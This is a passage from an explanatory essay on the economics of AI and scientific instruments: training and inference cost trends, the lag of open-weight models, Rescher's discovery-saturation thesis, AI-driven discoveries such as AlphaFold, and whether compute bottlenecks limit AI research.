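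And Huawei can't simply make more chips, because it lacks the memory for them. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. The stockpile is likely to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If it also smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11%.

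## Do AI models follow the same pattern?

AI models follow the same pattern, and on average both costs have moved faster than for the machines described so far. The cost of training a leading model has roughly doubled each year or grown faster, while the cost of training a model to a fixed standard has fallen by a factor of two to four each year. AI differs from colliders in that a follower can download a finished model or train a new one on its answers.

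### The cost of a frontier run

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost for 41 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it came out. A developer still owns its chips after a training run, so the team counted only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. At that rate, a 90-day run would use up about 8% of the hardware's value.

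On this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate. On average, 44% of the cost was for AI chips, 29% for the rest of the servers, 17% for the network connecting them and the remaining 10% or so for electricity.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for GPT-4 and three other models. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. That range may be too low for recent models, since final runs used only a small share of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

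They put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, the highest figure in their data, and calculated that a record run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continued. Growth seems to have been slower since then. Poleg reports a tenfold rise since GPT-4, which works out at about twofold a year. That puts the record at around $400 million in July 2026, compared with about $740 million on the older trend. These estimates depend on what outsiders can find out, so they could be missing a more expensive run.

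A newcomer needs far more money than one training run costs. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include spending on computers that serve customers, so they can grow faster than the cost of a single training run.

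### Two effects of cheaper training

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the growth in cost, because a dollar buys more calculation than it used to. Developers have also found ways to get more performance out of each calculation. Pilz and colleagues put these two improvements into one model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

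Here, i is the money a developer invests, f_h turns money into compute, and f_a turns compute into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Their model requires only that both functions improve over time. To get numbers out of it, suppose that the calculation a dollar buys grows at rate h, and that better algorithms make each calculation more useful at rate s. Then

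p = F(i · e^((h+s)t))

where F is some function that rises with its input. The quantity in the brackets is *effective compute*, the investment adjusted for better chips and algorithms. To keep performance fixed, effective compute has to stay the same, so the investment needed falls:

i = i₀ · e^(−(h+s)t)

This is the access effect. If the developer instead keeps spending i₀, effective compute grows at rate h + s and performance rises with it. This is the performance effect. In the cost formula for experiments, b = h + s.

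Pilz and colleagues give historical rates for both parts. Computation per dollar of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The compute needed to classify images to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In one year, the first trend cuts the cost of training to a fixed performance by a factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41, and the second by a factor of 2^(12/9) = 2.52. Together they cut it by a factor of about 3.6, so b is about 1.27, roughly twice the long-run average for DNA sequencing.

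In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. By 2021 it cost $5. Combining the two rates gives a predicted cost of about $6, but this agreement is weak evidence because the rate for algorithms comes from the same kind of task. The cost of training language models has fallen somewhat more slowly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year. Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 implies that the cost of training that model fell 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

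If a frontier developer's spending grows 2.4-fold a year and the effective compute it gets per dollar grows 3.6-fold, its total effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year.

### The price of using a model

Most users pay to run a model that somebody else has trained, usually at a price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how much it cost to get a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, between April 2024 and October 2025. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. Their largest set has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science.

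They then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the price depends on the score and the date:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

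Some earlier estimates of the fall in price were as high as 1,000-fold a year, partly because they compared prices per token. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, so a question can be expensive to answer even when each token is cheap.

To find out how much of the fall came from algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest, about a threefold improvement a year, to algorithms. If that is right, hardware and competition account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3. But because the threefold figure is a remainder, it also includes anything else that made open-weight models cheaper.

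The averages combine very different rates of decline. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, only 21 prices were available, too few to show whether prices fell at all.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a faster fall, 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725 times less. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new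 level can charge extra until competitors arrive. Companies can also sell at a loss, as a reader, Nils Lehr, commented, and then prices fall faster than costs.

Meanwhile, the newest models have not become cheaper to run. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running a benchmark on a model, regardless of its score, stayed flat or rose. On SWE-bench Verified it grew about 1.1-fold a year, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Better models were larger and reasoned for longer, which offset the savings, so a·g was close to b or slightly above it, as with the early accelerators.

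The philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a lasting burden. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but has to pay for long reasoning every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the burden is temporary for any particular task. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the cost falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later. Both can be right, because Ord is describing the cost of the newest abilities and Epoch AI is describing the cost of repeating old ones.

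### Do the tests flatter small models?

Developers can make a cheap model by *distillation*, in which a large model generates solutions to many problems and a smaller model is trained to imitate them. The smaller model can then get similar scores at a fraction of the running cost, though like the cheap genome, it depends on an expensive original.

The similar scores may exaggerate how similar the models are. According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not be real. Epoch AI also suspects that a model below some size can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developers distil it.

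This bias affects the rate at which prices fall only if it changes over time. If every cheap model were ten points worse than its score, a given level of real performance would cost more at every date, but its price could still fall just as fast. The bias probably matters most when a distilled copy first replaces the original at a given score, which may partly explain the very steep initial fall that Roodman and Bye found. The slower fall two years later, when buyers are mostly choosing between cheap models, is probably a safer guide.

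Some of the saving comes from leading models themselves, not from small imitations of them. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still about a third of what it had been eight months earlier, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

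Even an accurate test measures only part of the cost of doing a job. A company that uses a model for real work also pays for failed attempts and for workers to check the results, and those workers' wages aren't falling at the 13-fold annual rate.

### A few months behind

The delay before open-weight models match proprietary ones shows how long the leading developers keep an ability to themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models available on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks.

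Epoch AI used a different method for its own index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* also includes separate results for hacking and for a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking too, and The Decoder reports its figures in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

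| What was compared | When | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China), general index | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, US), general index | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
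| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

The figures depend on the method. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open-weight model must score higher, rather than just be too close to call. There is also no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to late 2025 was three months, so the general gap has widened slightly, but AISI found that the gap in hacking, previously between six and ten months, had narrowed.

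The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. All the comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

Still, the followers get close with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If compute needs halve every nine months, they would have fallen by only about a third in that time. The rest of the gap in compute could be due to distillation, faster progress in language models than in image classifiers, or tests that overstate Kimi's ability. Epoch AI's estimate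 of GPT-5's compute, which it labels "speculative", could also be wrong.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, reproducing it costs only as much as a download and a computer to run it on. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Models that aren't the best can also be useful or dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good without the safeguards.

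### Why cheap copies need not close the gap

Suppose one developer spends $100 million on each model and another spends $1 million, and both benefit equally from a 3.6-fold yearly fall in cost. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level after about 3.6 years, but the larger one keeps advancing at the same rate, so the lag stays at 3.6 years. If only the larger developer increases its budget, by 2.4-fold each year, the lag grows, and the smaller one doesn't match the larger one's year 3 level until nearly the end of year 9.

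Real followers are only months behind because they spend much more than 1% of the leader's budget and can learn from its models and published methods. But the newsletter Interconnects AI describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model five points behind on Epoch AI's index in September and noted that the gap reopens with every round of releases.

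The frontier companies also compete on price. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier companies' own models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. OpenAI, one of these companies, makes GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in the GPQA example.

The gap between leaders and followers can close when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Even a developer with a hundred times the compute of its rivals can barely improve on that.

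Suppose the error rate on some test halves each time effective compute quadruples. A leader with 100 times its follower's effective compute then makes a tenth as many errors. If the leader starts at 1% and the follower at 10%, the gap is nine percentage points. After four years of progress at the historical rates, with neither spending more, their error rates are about 0.08% and 0.8%. The ratio is the same, but the gap is only about 0.7 points, which most users would not notice.

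However, the gap between two models can close on an old benchmark as both approach the maximum score, yet remain wide on longer tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and one error ruins it, the leader in this example finishes about 92% of its jobs and the follower about 45%. SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by dividing the history of language models into eras and comparing models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

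Users' needs can limit how much capability is worth paying for. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones, and that either kind is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Someone who only needs help with such tasks has no reason to pay for a frontier model, even as frontier models improve.

This does not apply when models compete directly. In financial trading, for example, Pilz and colleagues expect that the owner of even a slightly better model could take most of the profit, because the owner only has to beat the other traders. A company that loses its technical lead when performance reaches a ceiling may also keep its customers if it used its years in the lead to build a large network of users or to cut its costs through scale.

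## Can major discoveries still be made with old machines?

A cheap sequencer, a paid-off chip factory or a downloaded AI model lets many people do what only a few could do before. If Rescher is right, this wider access is of limited use for making major discoveries, because researchers have already made the big discoveries a machine allows by the time it becomes cheap. An AI seeking important new knowledge would then soon face the high cost of experiments at the frontier.

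### Rescher's argument

People began by studying the conditions they live in, with ordinary temperatures, pressures, sizes and speeds. Rescher pictures each physical quantity as a dimension of a space, and science as an exploration outwards from this home region. His argument has five steps:

1. Major findings depend on new phenomena, which scientists reach by creating more extreme conditions or measuring more precisely.
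2. Instruments come in levels, each roughly ten times better than the last at something such as energy or sensitivity.
3. Each level allows a limited number of major findings. Once researchers have made them, further work at that level brings little. This is *discovery saturation*.
4. Interesting phenomena are not concentrated near everyday conditions, so there is always more to find further out.
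5. Each step outwards costs more than the one before, and the cost climbs steeply near a physical limit such as absolute zero or the speed of light.

Science can therefore go on forever, but at an ever higher cost. Rescher borrows the astronomer Arthur Eddington's analogy of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh. The fisherman never catches smaller fish, however carefully he studies the ones he has.

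Rescher also describes an instrument that became cheaper to reproduce as it lost its scientific value. Around 1900, research laboratories used the emanation electroscope to measure how quickly a radioactive gas decays. Graduate students were learning on it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949, and later a cheap model reached high schools. By then the research laboratories had put theirs in storage. He thinks repeating research is generally pointless, except to check a new result.

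The third step is the weakest. Part of it is true by definition, since nobody can make more major findings at a level where none are left. It matters in practice only if it means that researchers make most of a level's major findings fairly soon, and Rescher gives no measure of how long that takes.

The argument also applies less well to problems that are hard because they are complex, as many important problems are. One example is the search for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that began to superconduct at about 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and they won a Nobel Prize for it the next year. Physicists had been able to reach 20 kelvin, well below the temperature the discovery required, since 1898.

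They had changed the recipe, using a mixture of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements from 80, not counting different proportions or ways of baking them. Physicists had explored that temperature range thoroughly for ordinary metals but hardly at all for ceramics like this one.

### Discoveries that followed new tools

Rescher's view has some historical support. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions from new tools over 500 years and seven from new concepts, including those of Newton, Darwin and Einstein. The count was rough, and historians would draw up different lists.

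In *The exploration of the unknown*, Kellermann (2009) credits the major discoveries in radio astronomy to people who had powerful new instruments, often ones they had built themselves, and who were not trying to test a theory. He adds that designers of big telescopes have not predicted what their telescopes would become known for.

*Big and Small* (2010) plots ten Nobel Prize-winning astronomical discoveries against the scale of the instrument or research group, and concludes that big facilities have become more important over time. The evidence is thin, because there are only ten points and the author calls the scale subjective. One of the ten discoveries was also made with a second-hand machine. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which they had found with an antenna that Bell Labs built for satellite communication, though they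 had fitted it with a very sensitive receiver.

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, uses a much larger sample of 761 discoveries. It consists of all 533 that won a science Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. Using mainly the paper that announced each discovery, he recorded whether the researchers had made observations, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis or used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends human senses or thinking.

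Every Nobel discovery used at least one such method or instrument. Observation played a part in 94% of the discoveries, and experiments played a part in 75%. Only 6% involved neither, including Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes.

However, Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods. Statistical methods alone appear in 62% of the discoveries, and Penrose's proof qualifies because he used mathematics. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that would be an exception to a rule this broad, and the rule has little to do with how much an instrument costs.

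A discovery can also depend on a tool without needing a new one. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool had been developed recently and the discoverers were the first to apply it to that problem. He argues that new tools made all the major breakthroughs possible, even the accidental ones. *Predictable serendipity* (Krauss, 2026) finds that about one in six major discoveries reportedly involved luck, but that the luck usually came soon after a new tool was introduced. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery.

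This supports Rescher's argument. If almost anyone with a discharge tube could have found X-rays, the easy discoveries an instrument allows will be made quickly once many laboratories own it.

Another of Krauss's results is harder to reconcile with saturation. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced more than 350 fields to the tools that made them possible. New X-ray devices, microscopes, spectrometers and statistical techniques each opened more than ten fields. About a quarter of the 350, such as laser physics, are themselves methods, so they depend on a new tool by definition. An instrument that yields few new discoveries in one field may be almost unused in another. Max von Laue developed X-ray diffraction in 1912, and images made with the same technique on better equipment led to the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953.

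Scientists sometimes start with a question and build a tool to answer it. *Revolutions in Chemistry* describes physical chemists who invented instruments to solve specific research problems. The LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves in 2015, the same year its upgraded detectors started work. The discovery came quickly because physicists had spent decades designing an instrument specifically for it.

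### A new tool need not be an expensive one

Krauss lists the ten tools that contributed to the most later Nobel discoveries. By his estimates, six cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and the other four less than $10,000. These are some of them:

| Tool | Year | Inventors | Development cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Lawrence | $467 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Ruska | about $2,800 |
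| NMR spectrometer | 1946 | Bloch and Purcell | $7,379 |
| Maser, forerunner of the laser | 1954 | Townes | $5,944 |
| PCR, which copies DNA | 1985 | Mullis | up to a few hundred dollars |

These figures cover little more than materials, leaving out salaries and the laboratory. PCR also relied on decades of earlier enzyme research. The list ends in 1985, partly because later tools have had less time to win prizes, so it isn't evidence that important new tools are still this cheap.

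Even so, none of these inventors needed anything near a frontier budget. Lawrence's first accelerator cost $467, and the next one CERN hopes to build would cost about $19 billion. Costs escalated this way, as Rescher describes, because physicists kept pushing one quantity, energy, higher, so performance x in the cost formula grew enormously. Someone who invents a new way of observing things starts with a small x on a new cost curve.

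### Why discoveries now follow tools so quickly

Krauss (2026), in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, presents new tools as the main cause of major breakthroughs. He reports that the average gap between a major discovery and the tool behind it fell from 30 years in the 1800s to 21 years in the first half of the 1900s, 10 years in the second half and 6 years most recently. AcademicJobs, summarising one of his papers, reports that 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

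Short gaps are what Rescher would expect if researchers use up each new tool quickly. But gaps can also be short when tools never run out. Suppose that the number of available tools grows at rate ρ, and that each discovery comes from a tool picked at random from all those in existence, however old. Because most tools are recent, the average gap is

∫₀^∞ a · ρ · e^(−ρa) da = 1/ρ

where a is the age of the tool. If the number of tools grows by 3.3% a year, the average gap is 30 years. At 10% a year it is 10 years, although an old tool is still exactly as likely to produce a discovery as a new one.

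The growth in methods papers gives some evidence of how fast tools have multiplied. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a machine-learning program to classify more than 3 million papers. The share that mainly contributed a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. If the total number of papers grew by 4% a year, methods papers grew by about 6% a year, which would give an average gap of 17 years. A gap of 6 years would require growth of 17% a year. So the growing supply of tools could account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

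Researchers also tend to move to new tools. Imagine a field with 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 use recent instruments and 100 use old ones. If one in every hundred makes a major discovery with either kind of instrument, nine of the ten discoveries will come from recent instruments. Krauss's data contain only successes, so they can't be used to separate this effect from saturation. To do that, someone would have to count how many years of work with old and new tools went into each discovery.

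Prizes may skew the recent figures further. The delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has been growing, but according to Scientific American, "big-splash" discoveries still get recognition quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won only eight years after they turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes. A recent discovery is therefore in the sample only if its importance was clear early. This probably favours striking results from new instruments over slow reinterpretations of old data.

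Another likely cause is that inventions now tend to be made sooner after they become possible. (Roughly) Daily quotes a study by Brian Potter, who estimated when each of a long list of inventions first became possible. All 60 of those made after 1900 had been possible for 50 years or less, and three-quarters of them for ten years or less. Of the 30 that had been possible for more than a century before they were made, 29 date from before 1900.

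On these figures, people now leave fewer opportunities unused, which makes neglected discoveries with old equipment less likely. But the list can't include an invention that became possible in 1950 and that nobody has thought of yet. If a much more intelligent AI has an advantage with old machines, it would come from opportunities like this, and nobody knows how many there are.

### New results from old data

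The archive of the Hubble Space Telescope goes back to 1990 and is open to anyone. In 2026 two astronomers at the European Space Agency, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, reported searching it with a neural network trained to pick out strange-looking objects. The network processed almost 100 million small image cutouts in two and a half days. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 140 working years.

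O'Ryan and Gómez used a new method to search old images. After checking the program's best candidates by eye, they had nearly 1,400 anomalies, more than 800 of them undocumented. Most were known types of object, such as merging galaxies or galaxies whose gravity bends the light of others behind them, but a few dozen fitted no existing class. So far the search has produced a useful catalogue but no major discovery, though one of the unclassified objects could change that.

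AlphaFold is a much stronger case. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1971 they had also deposited the shapes they measured, mostly with X-rays, in the public Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these shapes and on databases of protein sequences. In a blind test in 2020, most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

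AlphaFold2 was a major discovery by Krauss's standard. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*). Training the final version took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which would cost about $34,000 at a rental price of roughly $1 per core-hour, not counting staff and failed attempts. DeepMind got the protein structures it used as training data for free. Curators of the data bank have put the cost of redoing an average structure at around $100,000, so replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

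AI has improved hurricane forecasts too. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) described GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the leading conventional model. GraphCast was trained on decades of past weather and starts each forecast from the same kinds of satellite and ground readings as older models. More accurate warnings can save lives, but they do not by themselves explain anything new about how hurricanes work.

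Protein design, Baker's own field, has drawn on the same old data. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) presented a program from his laboratory that was trained on the Protein Data Bank to design new proteins. They tested fewer than 100 designs for each of five target proteins, and about 19% of the designs bound their targets. Baker's group had already designed a protein with an entirely new shape in 2003, so the advance was a much higher success rate.

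Mathematics needs no instruments, so Rescher's theory of natural science doesn't cover it, but it shows what better analysis can do alone. The newsletter *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites a *New Scientist* report from January 2026 that amateurs using AI tools had stunned professional mathematicians with their progress on long-standing problems. Solving them took no new data, but amateurs could now use techniques that had previously required years of training.

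Some theoretical physics, like mathematics, can advance without new experiments. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes an example from February 2026 involving gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists from several universities and the Institute for Advanced Study reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in how gluons scatter, a subject physicists had studied for 40 years. Because the result is within an existing theory, it can't show whether that theory fails at energies nobody has reached.

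### Sticky tape and a light microscope

People have made major discoveries with ordinary equipment. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues at the University of Manchester used sticky tape to peel flakes from a piece of graphite until some were only one atom thick. Flakes this thin are just visible under an ordinary microscope when they sit on a suitable piece of oxidised silicon. The team used standard chip-making equipment to attach electrodes and measured how the material, graphene, conducts electricity. Geim and Novoselov won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010.

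Whether graphene counts against Krauss depends on what "new tool" means. Peeling graphite with tape was a new method of making one-atom-thick sheets, and researchers soon used it on other materials, but it didn't require a costly new instrument.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw curved bacteria in stomach samples through a microscope. In 1982 he and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, grew the bacteria, and they later showed that they cause most stomach ulcers, which doctors had usually blamed on stress and acid. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Other researchers had been reporting spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century. The work depended partly on a fairly recent tool, the flexible endoscope, which had made it much easier to take fresh samples from living patients, but hospitals were already using it.

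These cases have the same defect as Krauss's sample, because nobody remembers the researchers who looked through an ordinary microscope and found nothing important. The cases disprove a strict version of discovery saturation, in which old equipment yields no more major findings, but a weaker version, in which such findings become rare, could still be true.

### Is AI the new tool?

Krauss could reply that the AI cases fit his finding because AI is itself a new tool. He defines a sophisticated method as one that extends human perception and thinking, and a neural network does this. DeepMind applied a recent method to protein folding and made a major discovery soon afterwards. Krauss's page for *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* also quotes a review of the book in *Nature*, and the review's title calls AI systems "most useful as designers of new scientific tools".

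This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for expensive physical instruments. If software can be the new tool, a major discovery may need a new tool without needing a bigger telescope or collider.

Rescher could argue similarly that AI is the next technological level, since he includes data processing in his levels, and that the costly new instrument is a data centre. This fairly describes the general models that solve mathematical problems, since frontier training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It fits AlphaFold badly, whose training run cost $34,000. This argument also abandons the idea that researchers have to move into more extreme conditions to find anything new. AlphaFold's developers got their result from measurements that others had made over decades under ordinary laboratory conditions.

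Calling AI a tool does little to settle what intelligence alone could achieve. If a better mind counts as a new tool, Krauss's rule is compatible both with intelligence being enough and with it being useless without new machines.

AI could also help invent physical instruments. Krauss and colleagues think language models may make new methods easier to create, because the models can write code and design experimental protocols. But they leave open whether AI will mainly produce new methods or just more papers, and their data end in 2019. If some future tools are as cheap to develop as PCR or the first accelerator was, an AI that needed new instruments might still be able to get them built in an ordinary laboratory.

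### Short of data or short of analysis

In the cases above, the existing data already contained the answer, or enough of it. Whether that is true of other problems matters more than the age of the machines. Suppose two theories, A and B, compete to explain some data. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A after the data = odds of A before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If both theories predict the same result for every experiment anyone has done, the last fraction is 1 and the data leave the odds unchanged. A cleverer analyst can change that only by finding a flaw in one of the theories or thinking of a cheaper experiment that would separate them. Parts of particle physics are in this position, with many theories and too little collider data to choose between them, which is why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the field as an example of the limits to intelligence.

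A field is short of analysis when its data favour one answer but nobody has worked out which. Biologists had been collecting measurements for decades by the time the shapes of many proteins could be predicted from them, and the strange galaxies were already in Hubble's archive. More analysis, by people or machines, helps with such problems.

Many fields lack both good enough analysis and good enough data. A better weather model produces a better forecast from the same readings, but storms can grow from differences too small for today's instruments to measure. At some point, only more or better readings will improve the forecast.

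Biology has enormous amounts of data, but Asimov Press' *AI for Science* argues that much of it is too poor for discovery. Journals publish positive findings and leave out most of the others, and some published data are wrong or invented. The Protein Data Bank is an exception because it has standard formats, checks, and entries that all describe the same kind of thing. *AI for Science* is more optimistic about engineering, where existing data already speed up the work.

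Ordinary machines could fill much of this shortage, unlike the one in particle physics. Suppose biologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 wrong ones, so 64% of the positive results are right. They then repeat those 125 experiments independently with the same equipment. About 64 of the correct results and two of the wrong ones are positive again, so about 97% of the repeated positive results are right. Rescher allows for repetition to check new results but treats it as a minor part of science. In a field with this many errors, repetition could be one of the best uses of cheap old equipment.

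AI can also speed up analysis so much that data becomes the limit, because once a good program has searched an archive, the next one will usually find less in it. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. It is harder to learn how proteins move or behave inside a living cell from the data bank AlphaFold was trained on, because most of its entries show proteins held still in a crystal.

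## Must AI research be tested at the largest scale?

AI research can generate new data on existing machines, and researchers have tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments in this field. An AI trying to improve AI could run thousands of cheap tests on small models or a few *frontier experiments*, which are test runs at or near the scale of the largest current models. If the record training run costs about $400 million, a test at a thousandth of that scale costs about $400,000, and one the size of Karpathy's GPT-2 copy costs $73. If the results of small tests hold for the largest models, an AI researcher can rely mostly on experiments that are already cheap and getting cheaper. If they don't, every important idea needs a frontier experiment, and those get more expensive as the largest models grow.

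The answer matters for a possible *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating. In the software-only version, this happens without additional chips. Sceptics argue that the AI systems would soon run short of compute for their experiments.

### How thinking and compute combine

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research with an equation that economists use for invention in general:

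dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is cognitive labour, the work of human or AI researchers. θ sets the overall pace. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. F combines compute and labour into research effort:

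F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed while labour grows, with equal weights and a starting effort of 1.

| Labour, relative to the start | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
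| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, compute is a bottleneck and adding researchers raises effort only up to a limit, but there is no such limit when σ is 1 or more.

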